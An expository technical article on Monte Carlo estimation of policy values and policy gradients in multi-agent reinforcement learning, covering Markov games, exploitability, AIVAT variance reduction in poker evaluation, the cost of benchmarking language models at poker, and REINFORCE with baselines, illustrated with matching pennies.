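# Monte Carlo estimation of values and policy gradients in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what it costs in samples

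## Games, policies and learning from sampled play

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several decision-makers can learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Each *player*, or *agent*, takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. The players might be programs at a poker table, robots on one team or bidders in a simulated auction. Usually a player has no complete description of the game that it could solve on paper, so it estimates what it needs by averaging over the games it has played. This is called Monte Carlo estimation. The two main quantities it estimates are the *value* of a policy, which is the reward the policy earns on average, and the *policy gradient*, which is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises that average. Both estimates are noisy, and the main drawback of learning this way is the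 number of games needed to reduce the noise.

### The game and its vocabulary

The standard model is the *Markov game*, which Littman introduced to the field in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). It has $N$ players and a set of states. In each state $s$, every player $i$ simultaneously picks an action $a_i$ from its own set of actions. The state and the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ determine each player's reward $r_i(s,a)$ and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of each possible next state $s'$. As *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) notes, Markov games include both the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual single-player model of reinforcement learning, and the ordinary table of payoffs, which has a single state.

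Matching pennies is one of the smallest useful examples. Two players each turn a coin to heads or tails and reveal their coins at the same time. Player 1 receives +1 if the coins match and −1 if they do not; player 2 receives the opposite, which makes the game *zero-sum*. The game has one state and two actions per player, and it ends after one joint action.

A *policy* $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ gives the probability with which player $i$ takes each action in each state. In matching pennies, a policy is a single number, the probability of showing heads, which is $p$ for player 1 and $q$ for player 2. A *rollout* is one complete play of the game with given policies, used as a random sample. The *return* is the total reward a player collects in a rollout, $G_i = \sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}$, where the discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ makes later rewards count for less. One round of matching pennies is a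 rollout, and if player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails, player 1's return is −1.

The *state value* $V_i(s)$ is the average return of player $i$ from state $s$ onward when all players follow their policies. The *action value* $Q_i$ is the same average after a specified first action. In a game, this can be the joint action, as in $Q_1(\text{heads}, \text{tails}) = -1$, or only the player's own action, in which case the value also averages over what the others do. With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.6$, player 1's own action value is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ for heads and −0.2 for tails. The state value is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.2) = 0.12$, or in general $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. The *advantage* of an action is its action value minus the state value, here 0.08 for heads and −0.32 for tails.

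Simultaneous moves are a form of hidden information. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a widely used software library of games, explains this with rock-paper-scissors. The first player writes down a move and lays the paper face down, then the second chooses without looking. The players now act in turn, but the second cannot tell which of three situations it is in. Game theorists call a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart an *information set*. In poker, an information set contains all the deals that fit the cards a player can see. A policy can depend only on what its player observes, so it must assign the same probabilities throughout an information set. This is why good play is often random. Littman points out that a predictable player of rock-paper-scissors loses consistently, whereas in turn-based games with nothing hidden, such as backgammon,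 some deterministic policy always does as well as the best random one.

Lanctot and colleagues represent dice rolls and card deals as the moves of an extra player, *chance*, whose policy never changes, so these events need no separate treatment.

### Fixing the other players

An opponent whose policy never changes is, for the purposes of calculation, more chance. This allows a learner to treat the other players as part of the environment. Suppose every player except $i$ keeps a fixed policy, and write $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ for the probability that the others together choose the actions $a_{-i}$ in state $s$. Player $i$'s expected reward for its own action $a_i$ is then the average over what the others might do:

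$$\bar r_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The odds of the next state average in the same way:

$$\bar P_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The notation no longer includes the other players. The states, one player's actions, the reward function and the transition probabilities form an MDP. This holds even if the other players don't act independently of one another. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) uses the same reduction for a player who deviates alone from a policy that coordinates everyone's actions.

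With $q = 0.6$, matching pennies becomes a choice between two slot machines, with an average reward of 0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails. Player 2's policy can also affect transitions, as in a variant where the players go another round whenever the coins match and stop when they do not. Heads then leads to another round with probability 0.6 and tails with probability 0.4. Without discounting, the value of always playing heads satisfies $V = 0.2 + 0.6V$, so $V = 0.5$. Player 2's policy enters this equation only through the average reward, 0.2, and the probability of another round, 0.6.

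The reduction holds only if the other players stay fixed for as long as the data are in use. Littman notes that in the single-agent framework in general, other agents can only be part of the environment and are "therefore fixed in their behavior". If player 2 drifts from $q = 0.6$ to $q = 0.4$, the average reward for heads goes from 0.2 to −0.2, and the earlier rollouts no longer describe the learner's current problem. The formulas above also assume that the other players respond only to the current state. If an opponent has a memory, the learner still has a single-player problem, but the state has to include whatever that opponent remembers. If some cards are hidden, the problem is still single-player, but the learner cannot see its true state.

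Averaging also hides the variance in rewards. Against $q = 0.6$, heads has an average reward of 0.2, but each play gives +1 or −1, with a variance of $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$. In matching pennies, the two players' choices fully determine the reward, so all of this variance comes from player 2's choice. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that, as a result, an agent cannot tell whether a better outcome came from its own change of behaviour or from another agent's action.

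A *model-free* learner learns from rollouts, without access to $\bar r_i$ or $\bar P_i$. Its calculations cannot use known rules, probabilities or opponents' policies, which excludes exact methods such as the OpenSpiel routine that computes expected returns by traversing the entire game tree. The learner may use a simulator, but only to play games. Model-based methods, such as the one in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022), estimate the game's transition probabilities from data and compute policies within the estimated game.

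### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

A *best response* to $\pi_{-i}$ is a policy with the highest expected return against it. Because the reduced problem is an MDP, a best response always exists, and *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023) states that it can always be deterministic. In matching pennies, player 1's best response is to show heads every time if $q > 1/2$ and tails every time if $q < 1/2$, which earns $|2q-1|$ on average. If $q = 1/2$, every policy earns 0 on average, so every policy is a best response.

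A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies that are best responses to one another, so no player gains by changing only its own. If $q$ were above one half, player 1 would always show heads, and player 2 would then do better by always showing tails. The same argument rules out every other imbalance, so the only equilibrium is $p = q = 1/2$, with a value of 0 to both players. Although each player always has a deterministic best response, the equilibrium is random, so an algorithm that can only output deterministic policies cannot represent it. In an *ε-equilibrium*, each player can gain at most ε by changing only its own policy.

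*Exploitability* measures how much best-responding opponents can gain against a policy. An opponent who knows player 1's policy $p$ can gain $|2p-1|$, which is 0 for a fair coin, 0.6 for $p = 0.8$, and 1 for a player who always shows heads. Published figures follow at least three conventions, which give different numbers for the same pair of policies, such as $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.6$. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) scores each policy separately, as the best responder's payoff minus its equilibrium payoff, which gives 0.6 for player 1 and 0.2 for player 2. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) adds the two scores and calls the total, 0.8, exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues call that total NashConv and use "exploitability" for the average over players, 0.4.

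*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) also uses the average. Fan and Farina note that an average of $\varepsilon$ over $n$ players guarantees only that no single player can gain more than $n\varepsilon$. Under every convention, the measure is zero exactly at an equilibrium. But a factor of two is easy to miss when comparing papers, and it matters more when the number of games needed depends on the required accuracy.

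In two-player zero-sum games, low exploitability is a worst-case guarantee. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that a policy pair with zero exploitability at least ties on average with any opponent if it plays each side half the time. With three or more players, an equilibrium still means that no player can gain by deviating alone, but it does not protect a player against two others who change their policies together.

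### Three questions about one policy

Three questions about a learner's policy need separate answers: how good it is against the opponents it faces, how it should change, and how good it is against the worst opponent. If player 1 always shows heads and player 2 tosses a fair coin, the average return is 0, the same as at equilibrium. The derivative of that return with respect to $p$ is $2(2q-1)$, which is also 0 because $q = 1/2$. Exact gradient ascent would therefore leave the policy unchanged, even though it loses every game against the worst opponent.

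Littman's experiments show the gap in a larger game, two-player soccer on a four-by-five grid. He trained one policy with Q-learning, a standard single-player method, against an opponent that moved at random. In testing, it won 99.4% of its completed games against a random opponent. He then froze the policy and trained a challenger specifically to beat it, and the policy won no games against that challenger. Training two Q-learners against each other gave 99.5% against random play and, again, 0% against a challenger. Policies from minimax-Q, an algorithm Littman designed to guard against the worst opponent, did no better against random play (99.3%), but they won 35.0% and 37.5% of games against their own challengers. The results against the random opponent did not reveal this difference. Q-learning did worse against challengers partly because it looks for deterministic policies, and every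 deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

Recent papers tend to report exploitability and performance against specific opponents separately. *NashPG* (2025), which proposes a policy gradient method for finding equilibria, reports exact exploitability for two miniature versions of poker. For larger games, it reports the average payoff over 1,024 games against each rival method's final policy, along with an approximate exploitability obtained by training a new opponent against the frozen policy.

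In matching pennies, a policy update can go wrong in three separate ways. The first is having too few samples. If player 2 plays heads with probability $q = 0.6$, a player who tries heads ten times will see a negative average reward about one time in six and wrongly conclude that tails is better. Playing more games fixes this. It does not fix the second problem, which arises if player 2 moves to $q = 0.4$ while the data are being collected, because the average then mixes rewards against two different policies. The third is that the update rule itself may fail, even if both players know their gradients exactly and follow them. Player 1 moves toward heads when player 2 favours heads, player 2 responds by moving toward tails, player 1 follows, and the pair circles the equilibrium without settling on it. More rollouts would not help, because the gradients are already exact. Rudolph and colleagues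 say that plain policy gradient methods generally tend to cycle, diverge or behave chaotically when they train against themselves in such games.

### Players, pools and samples

In this literature, "population size" can mean the number of players in a game, $N$, or the number of policies in a pool, $M$. The rules of the game set $N$, and adding a player changes the game. With two actions each, two players have 4 joint actions and ten players have 1,024, and each player's reward may depend on more choices that it does not control. The experimenter chooses $M$. Rudolph and colleagues describe a "metagame" in which a move is the choice of a policy from such a pool, and the payoff is the expected return when the chosen policies play each other. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) builds such a pool by adding new best responses.

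A pool for matching pennies might hold "always heads", "always tails" and "toss a fair coin" for each side. Then there are $N = 2$ players with $M = 3$ policies each, so the payoff table has $M^N = 9$ entries. Adding a fourth policy creates more entries to estimate, but it doesn't change the game or the noise in a rollout between any two policies already in the pool.

Sample counts also come in different units. A *step* is one joint action and the transition that follows. An *episode*, or rollout, is one complete game. A *match* is a batch of episodes between the same policies, like the 1,024 games in *NashPG*. Episode length depends on who is playing, so converting between steps and episodes requires knowing the pairing. In Littman's tests, 100,000 steps produced anywhere from 1,200 to 14,300 completed games. The units also aren't equally informative. An episode of fifty steps contains fifty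 observed transitions, but it gives each player only one independent draw of the return from the opening position.

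## Estimating a policy's value against a fixed opponent

Each rollout between a policy and a fixed opponent gives one independent draw of the policy's return. The simplest estimate of the policy's value is the average of $n$ such draws:

$$\hat V_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} G^{(k)}.$$

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is correct on average, though any single estimate will have some error. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the return in one rollout, the estimate has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Its standard deviation, called the *standard error*, is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the standard error takes four times as many games. In matching pennies with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.6$, player 1's value is 0.12 and $\sigma$ is about 0.99. After 100 rounds the standard error is about 0.1, and the estimate will be negative about one time in ten even though the true value is positive.

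### How many games one matchup needs

Suppose a policy wins about half its games, and an experimenter wants to estimate its win rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0 gives $\sigma = 0.5$. Over many games, the average is approximately normally distributed, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true win rate about 95% of the time. The experimenter therefore needs $n \approx (1.96 \times 0.5 / 0.01)^2$, or about 9,600 games.

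Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee without the normal approximation and without any knowledge of $\sigma$. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 18,400 games. The additional games are needed because the guarantee covers every distribution of payoffs in the range.

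The two answers differ by only a factor of two here because a win rate near 50% has the largest variance that the range allows. The gap is much larger in poker. Most work on evaluation there uses heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em, where a typical hand moves few chips but either player can lose a whole stack. Results are measured in *big blinds*, the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand over a million hands between two copies of a weak program with stacks of 100 big blinds. Estimating the value to within one big blind per hand with 95% confidence then takes about 650 hands by the normal approximation, but about 74,000 by Hoeffding's bound, scaled to payoffs between −100 and 100.

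A margin of one big blind per hand is also far too coarse. Strong professionals win around 5 big blinds per hundred hands, according to Provost, Ilenic and colleagues in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026). Estimating a value to within that amount takes about 259,000 hands, even by the normal approximation. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico and won by more than 9 big blinds per hundred. Burch and colleagues describe that result as only marginally statistically significant. This is consistent with a standard deviation of 13 big blinds, which gives a 95% margin of about 9 per hundred after 80,000 hands.

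### Where the noise comes from

The return varies between rollouts because of chance events and random actions by the policy and the opponent. An evaluator who knows the probabilities of some of these can remove part of the noise without playing more games.

Matching pennies has no chance events, so the variance of player 1's score, 0.986, comes entirely from the two players' coins. Suppose the evaluator knows that player 1 shows heads with probability 0.8. Player 2 chose without seeing player 1's coin and would have shown the same side either way, so the evaluator can replace the actual score with its average over player 1's coin. This average is 0.6 if player 2 showed heads and −0.6 if player 2 showed tails. The long-run average is still 0.12, but the variance drops to 0.346. The remaining variance comes from player 2's coin, and an evaluator who does not know $q$ cannot remove it.

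This technique is called *imaginary observations*. In poker, one recorded hand can stand in for all the private cards that a player with a known strategy might have held, because the opponent could not see those cards.

### Control variates

A *control variate* is a second quantity, measured in the same rollout, whose true average the evaluator already knows. If $w$ is that quantity and $\omega$ its average, the corrected return is

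$$\hat G = G - c\,(w - \omega).$$

The correction has mean zero for any constant $c$ fixed in advance, so the estimate remains unbiased. Setting $c = \mathrm{Cov}(G,w)/\mathrm{Var}(w)$ minimizes the variance, leaving a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the original, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $G$ and $w$. For example, a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%. Baselines in policy gradient estimates use the same idea.

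In card games, the luck of the deal is a natural control variate. Suppose a player is equally likely to receive a good or a bad card, and wins 3 chips on average with the good card but loses 1 on average with the bad one. The value of the game is then 1 chip. The evaluator subtracts 2 chips from each result with a good card and adds 2 to each result with a bad one. This leaves the expected result unchanged and removes the variance due to the deal.

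### How AIVAT works

The action-informed value assessment tool (AIVAT) extends this kind of correction from the deal to the players' decisions. It needs the probabilities of the chance events, the complete strategy of at least one player, and a *heuristic value function* $u$, a guess at how much each situation is worth. The known strategy can be the policy under evaluation or its opponent's. The procedure has five steps.

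1. Fix $u$ before looking at any of the hands.
2. After each hand, compute a base value by averaging the payoff over all the private cards the known player could have held. Each possibility $z'$ has payoff $v(z')$ and a weight $\pi(z')$, the probability that chance and the known player would have produced it. The base value is $\sum \pi(z')\,v(z') \,/ \sum \pi(z')$. The unknown player's probabilities are the same in every term, so they cancel.
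3. For each chance event and each decision by the known player, add a correction. If the possible outcomes $a$ have probabilities $p(a)$ and $a^*$ is the one that occurred, the correction is $\sum_a p(a)\,u(a) - u(a^*)$. The full version also averages $u$ over the known player's possible private cards.
4. Leave the unknown player's decisions uncorrected.
5. Average the corrected values, and compute the standard error from their spread.

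The estimate is unbiased because $a^*$ is drawn from $p$. The expected value of $u(a^*)$ is therefore $\sum_a p(a)\,u(a)$, so the correction has mean zero however poor a guess $u$ is. The quality of $u$ affects only how much noise the correction removes.

Burch and colleagues compared AIVAT with its predecessors on the million hands described above. One of these, MIVAT, corrects only for chance events. The last column comes from applying the normal approximation to their standard deviations.

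| Estimator | Standard deviation (big blinds per hand) | Hands needed for ±5 per hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 13.0 | 259,000 |
| MIVAT | 10.6 | 174,000 |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 8.0 | 99,000 |
| AIVAT, one player's strategy known | 4.0 | 25,000 |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation by slightly more than a factor of three, so it needed about a tenth of the hands for the same precision. The heuristic was crude because it came from a simplified version of the game in which most card situations were indistinguishable. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT was even more effective with DeepStack, a much stronger poker program, and links lower variance to better value estimates.

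AIVAT removes less variance when the evaluator knows fewer players' strategies, because each unknown player's decisions stay in the result as noise. If the evaluator knows only the chance probabilities, AIVAT is identical to MIVAT. For example, Pluribus, a poker program, played 10,000 published hands at a table with five human professionals. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) lists several estimates of its win rate in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The raw result was −70 with a standard error of 88. The original evaluators, who had access to Pluribus's strategy, used AIVAT and obtained +48 with a standard error of 25. A version of MIVAT, without that access, had a standard error of 85, only slightly below the raw result's 88. Part of the gap between AIVAT and MIVAT may be due to a worse heuristic as well as the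 missing strategy.

Knowing more of the players' strategies does not always reduce variance. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, Burch and colleagues matched an equilibrium player against one that called or raised at random, using a heuristic that assumed equilibrium play on both sides. The standard deviation was 1.44 chips when they corrected for only the equilibrium player's decisions and 1.78 when they corrected for both players' decisions, presumably because the heuristic was inaccurate for the random player's actions.

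### When the estimate stops being unbiased

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased has conditions, and several kinds of error look similar but have different effects.

A bad heuristic that is fixed in advance adds noise but not bias. In the card game above, suppose the heuristic values a good card at 10 chips and a bad one at 0. The corrections become −5 and +5, which still average zero, so the expected estimate is still 1. But results now average −2 after a good card and +4 after a bad one, so the deal contributes a variance of 9, compared with 4 without correction. In practice, one of the heuristics that Kim and Sandholm trained raised the standard error on the Pluribus hands from 88 to 99.

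A wrong belief about the opponent is equally harmless if it affects only the heuristic. The random player in the Leduc test was nothing like the opponent assumed in the heuristic. With corrections only for the equilibrium player's decisions, the estimate was 0.691 chips per hand, well within sampling error of the true value of 0.694.

Wrong probabilities do cause bias. If good cards come half the time but the evaluator uses 60%, the evaluator calculates the deal's expected worth as 1.4 chips instead of 1. The corrected results then average 0.4 chips too high, however many games are played. Chance probabilities are usually public, so the main risk is correcting a player's decisions with a strategy that the player does not follow. Li, Chen and Huang (2026) give the exact requirement in *AV-AIVAT*. At every corrected decision, the evaluator must know the true action probabilities given everything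 that came before, and must decide whether to apply the correction before seeing the action.

The most serious error is fitting the heuristic to the hands under evaluation, because $u$ then depends on which actions occurred and the corrections no longer average zero. Kim and Sandholm treated every output of the heuristic as a free parameter and chose the values that minimised the sample variance on the 10,000 Pluribus hands. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with standard errors between 25 and 113. Poker players consider 100 an immense win rate, and in a zero-sum game the players cannot all win. Kim and Sandholm then adjusted the heuristic to make each player's result as significant as possible, first in one direction and then in the other. Every player had a statistically significant win under one adjustment and a statistically significant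 loss under the other, and the largest of the 28 p-values was below $10^{-63}$.

This was a deliberate attack with a very flexible heuristic, and Kim and Sandholm know of no published evaluation that made the mistake. They conclude that evaluators should fix the heuristic before observing the data. Li and colleagues show that a slightly weaker rule is enough. The heuristic can keep learning during an evaluation, as long as the version applied to each hand uses only data from earlier hands.

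Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where the heuristic is uncertain. In their test, this lowered the standard error of their estimate from 99 to 75, which corresponds to needing 43.0% fewer hands for the same precision. The raw result had a standard error of 88, lower than their unweighted estimate, so the reduction relative to the raw result is only about 27%. Weighting can also reintroduce bias, because giving unusual hands less weight shifts the average if the player does better or worse in them. They estimate this bias at about 3 thousandths of a big blind, which is small compared with the standard error.

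### Stopping early

To save games, an evaluator might watch the running result and stop once it looks decisive. The usual 95% interval is not valid under this rule because its guarantee applies only when the number of games is chosen in advance. In a simulation by Li and colleagues with no real difference, stopping at the first check that looked favourable produced a false positive 61% of the time.

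Their remedy is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with 95% probability, so the evaluator can stop at any point. They applied two kinds of confidence sequence to 71,439 hands played by 15 configurations of language-model agents. On these hands, AIVAT had reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. With one kind, evaluation without AIVAT needed a median of 74 times as many hands to reach a precision of one big blind per hand.

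That figure needs caution because its guarantee is asymptotic, holding only as the number of hands grows large, and AIVAT makes evaluations stop very early. At a precision of half a big blind, the median stopping time was under 60 hands. In resampling tests, the false-positive rate on AIVAT-corrected results averaged 12.4%, against a nominal 5%. The other kind of sequence has an exact guarantee for payoffs with a known bound $B$, but with it AIVAT saved much less, a median factor of 1.37. Its intervals have a half-width of at least $4B\ln(2/\delta)/n$ regardless of the variance, so with $B = 200$ big blinds, a precision of one big blind takes at least 2,950 hands. Even the 1.37 is only descriptive, because the bound of 200 is proven for the raw payoffs but not for the corrected ones.

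### The cost of testing language models at poker

These savings reduce the dollar cost of evaluating language models, since every decision requires a paid call to the model. Provost and colleagues had 14 models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates a Nash equilibrium. The cost ranged from $3 for GPT-5.4 Nano to $1,915 for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. The evaluators do not know the models' action probabilities, so they apply AIVAT using GTO Wizard AI's strategy.

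After the corrections, every model lost, including some that had won actual chips. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16.0 big blinds per hundred hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won 20.9 in actual chips, but averaging over the cards that GTO Wizard AI could have held reduced this to 5.6. Subtracting the estimated 7.2 it gained from lucky cards and 18.8 from opponent choices that happened to favor it leaves a loss of about 20.4. GPT-5.4 went from a win of 29.1 to a loss of 17.8.

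The ranking near the top is much less certain than the signs of the estimates. The detailed results give standard deviations of 3.0 for GPT-5.3's estimate and 4.4 for Claude Opus 4.6's, so the gap between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error. The margins in the main results are also inconsistent, because Claude Opus 4.6's is 1.96 times its standard deviation, while GPT-5.3's is its standard deviation rounded.

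The number of hands AIVAT saves on this platform depends on the heuristic, the players and the game, so no single factor applies. Provost and colleagues claim a factor of ten, the same as in the original AIVAT paper. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports a roughly 30-fold reduction in variance. *AV-AIVAT* reports a median factor of 54, with individual configurations ranging from 24 to 86. This estimate is the best supported of the three because it comes from comparing raw and corrected results for the same hands.

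By the 30-fold figure, 5,000 corrected hands are as informative as 150,000 raw ones. *PokerSkill* reports inference costs of $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, so testing one configuration costs $350 to $1,500 with AIVAT and $10,500 to $45,000 without it. The paper's main result depended on this precision. Giving GPT-5.5 expert-written poker guidance reduced its loss from 132 to 57 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with published margins of ±25 and ±21. Without AIVAT, the same number of hands would have given margins of roughly ±137 and ±115, both wider than the improvement of 75.

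Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, had ten language models play one another and used *duplicate* deals instead of AIVAT, which can correct only for the cards when neither player's action probabilities are available. They played each sequence of 100 hands twice, with the seats and cards swapped, so that both models faced the same luck. They also played far more hands, 20,000 for each pair and 900,000 in total. The models could see all the earlier hands in a sequence and adapt to their opponents, so the hands were not independent, and $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ with $n = 20{,}000$ would give the wrong standard error. The researchers therefore computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole 100-hand sequences.

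### A precise value against one opponent

None of these methods lets us infer a policy's value against one opponent from its value against another. Strengths can be *intransitive*, as when rock loses to paper and paper loses to scissors, but scissors loses to rock. In the poker results of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, GPT-5 mini had by far the worst average, losing 94.9 big blinds per hundred hands, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Grok 4 had the third-best average but a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Some of this discrepancy arises because winning many matches is different from winning many chips, but either way the average over opponents was a poor guide to particular matchups.

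Even a very strong fixed opponent can leave some mistakes undetected. Provost and colleagues point out that their benchmark, which uses a single unchanging opponent, penalises actions that lose chips against near-perfect play but misses sound actions that are chosen too often or too rarely. Always showing heads in matching pennies is one such mistake, and no number of games against an opponent who plays heads and tails with equal probability would reveal it.

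## The policy gradient when the opponent is part of the environment

A precise value estimate shows how well a policy is doing but not how to improve it. A learner could change each parameter slightly and replay enough games to measure the effect, but this is impractical for a language model with billions of parameters. The *score-function* estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 as REINFORCE, gives a noisy estimate of the whole gradient from ordinary rollouts.

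### From the probability of a rollout to a gradient

Suppose player $i$ has a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and all the other players are fixed. The probability of a rollout $\tau$ is the product of the probabilities of everything that happened in it:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_t)\;\pi_{-i}(a_{-i,t} \mid s_t)\;P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

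where $\mu$ gives the odds of each starting state. The policy's expected return is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,G_i(\tau)$. Changing $\theta$ does not change the return of any particular rollout, only how likely that rollout is, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau \nabla P_\theta(\tau)\,G_i(\tau).$$

This sum runs over every possible rollout, far too many to compute. The identity $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta \nabla \log P_\theta$ turns it into an average over rollouts, which the learner can estimate by playing:

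$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[G_i(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and only the learner's own action probabilities contain $\theta$. The terms for the starting state, the other players and the transitions all have zero gradient. What remains is the estimator from one rollout:

$$\hat g = G_i(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_t).$$

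The gradient of the log-probability is called the *score*. A step along $\hat g$ makes the learner's actions more likely if a positive return followed them and less likely if a negative return did. If some information is hidden, the learner's observation replaces $s_t$.

The opponent's probabilities still affect the policy gradient, because they determine how often each rollout occurs. But the learner samples from them by playing, so it needs no model of the opponent. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, which they could access only through a commercial API. The learner's win rate against it rose from 0% after 16 training steps to 62.5% after 384.

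An action cannot affect rewards the player has already collected, so a learner can multiply each score by the return from that step onward instead of the whole return. This leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged and usually reduces its noise. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for games with rewards on each turn. It makes no difference in SPIRAL's games, where the only reward comes at the end.

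### Subtracting a baseline

If every return in a game lies between 9 and 11, the estimator pushes up the probability of every action the learner takes, good or bad. The pushes cancel on average, because an action that is taken more often gets smaller pushes, but they make individual estimates very noisy. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the return removes most of this noise without changing the average. For any $b$ that does not depend on the learner's action,

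$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = b\,\nabla\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The score is therefore a control variate with a known average of zero, and $b$ is its coefficient. The proof holds when $b$ depends on the state, the player's role and the results of other games, but not when it depends on the action being scored or anything that follows from that action, including the outcome of the same game.

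The expected return is the usual choice of baseline. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, give a condition under which it is the best constant. If the squared length of the rollout's score, $S$, is uncorrelated with the squared residual $(G-b)^2$, the variance of one gradient sample is

$$\big(\sigma^2 + (b-\mu)^2\big)\,\mathbb{E}\|S\|^2 - \|\nabla J\|^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the return. A baseline can remove the $(b-\mu)^2$ term, but it cannot touch $\sigma^2$.

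### Gradient noise in matching pennies

Let player 1 show heads with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the sigmoid of a single parameter, against an opponent who shows heads with probability $q$. The score is $1-p$ for heads and $-p$ for tails. At $p = 1/2$ these are $+1/2$ and $-1/2$, and the return is $\pm1$, so every gradient sample is either $+1/2$ or $-1/2$:

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
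|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | $(+1)(+\tfrac12) = +\tfrac12$ | $(-1)(+\tfrac12) = -\tfrac12$ |
| Player 1 shows tails | $(-1)(-\tfrac12) = +\tfrac12$ | $(+1)(-\tfrac12) = -\tfrac12$ |

The average is $\tfrac12 q - \tfrac12(1-q) = (2q-1)/2$, which is the exact gradient. The variance is $\tfrac14 - (2q-1)^2/4$. At $q = 0.6$ the gradient is 0.1 and the variance is 0.24, so reducing the standard error to 10% of the gradient takes $0.24/0.01^2 = 2{,}400$ games. The next table repeats the calculation for other opponents. Its last column gives the number of games needed for the estimate to have the right sign with 97.5% probability, by the normal approximation.

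| $q$ | Gradient | Variance | Games for a 10% standard error | Games for the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 300 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 2,400 | 92 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.2499 | about 250,000 | 9,600 |
| 0.501 | 0.001 | 0.249999 | about 25 million | 960,000 |

As the opponent approaches the equilibrium at $q = 1/2$, the gradient shrinks to zero but the noise in its estimate remains. The number of games needed to estimate the gradient to a given relative accuracy therefore grows roughly as $1/(2q-1)^2$. A fixed standard error of 0.01, by contrast, takes at most about 2,500 games, whatever the opponent does. A learner who gets the direction wrong against $q = 0.51$ also has little to lose, since even a best response earns only 0.02 per game. The number of games becomes a real obstacle when a learner has to follow such small gradients to get close to an equilibrium.

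All of the variance in this example comes from the opponent. Each column of the first table holds a single value, so player 1's own coin has no effect on the sample. Averaging over that coin therefore removes none of the variance, although it removed most of it when the task was to estimate the value of a policy. Averaging over player 2's coin would remove all of it, but this requires knowing $q$, which a model-free learner does not know. A learner who knew $q$ could replace the return with the action value, $2q-1$ for heads and $-(2q-1)$ for tails, and every sample would then equal $(2q-1)/2$.

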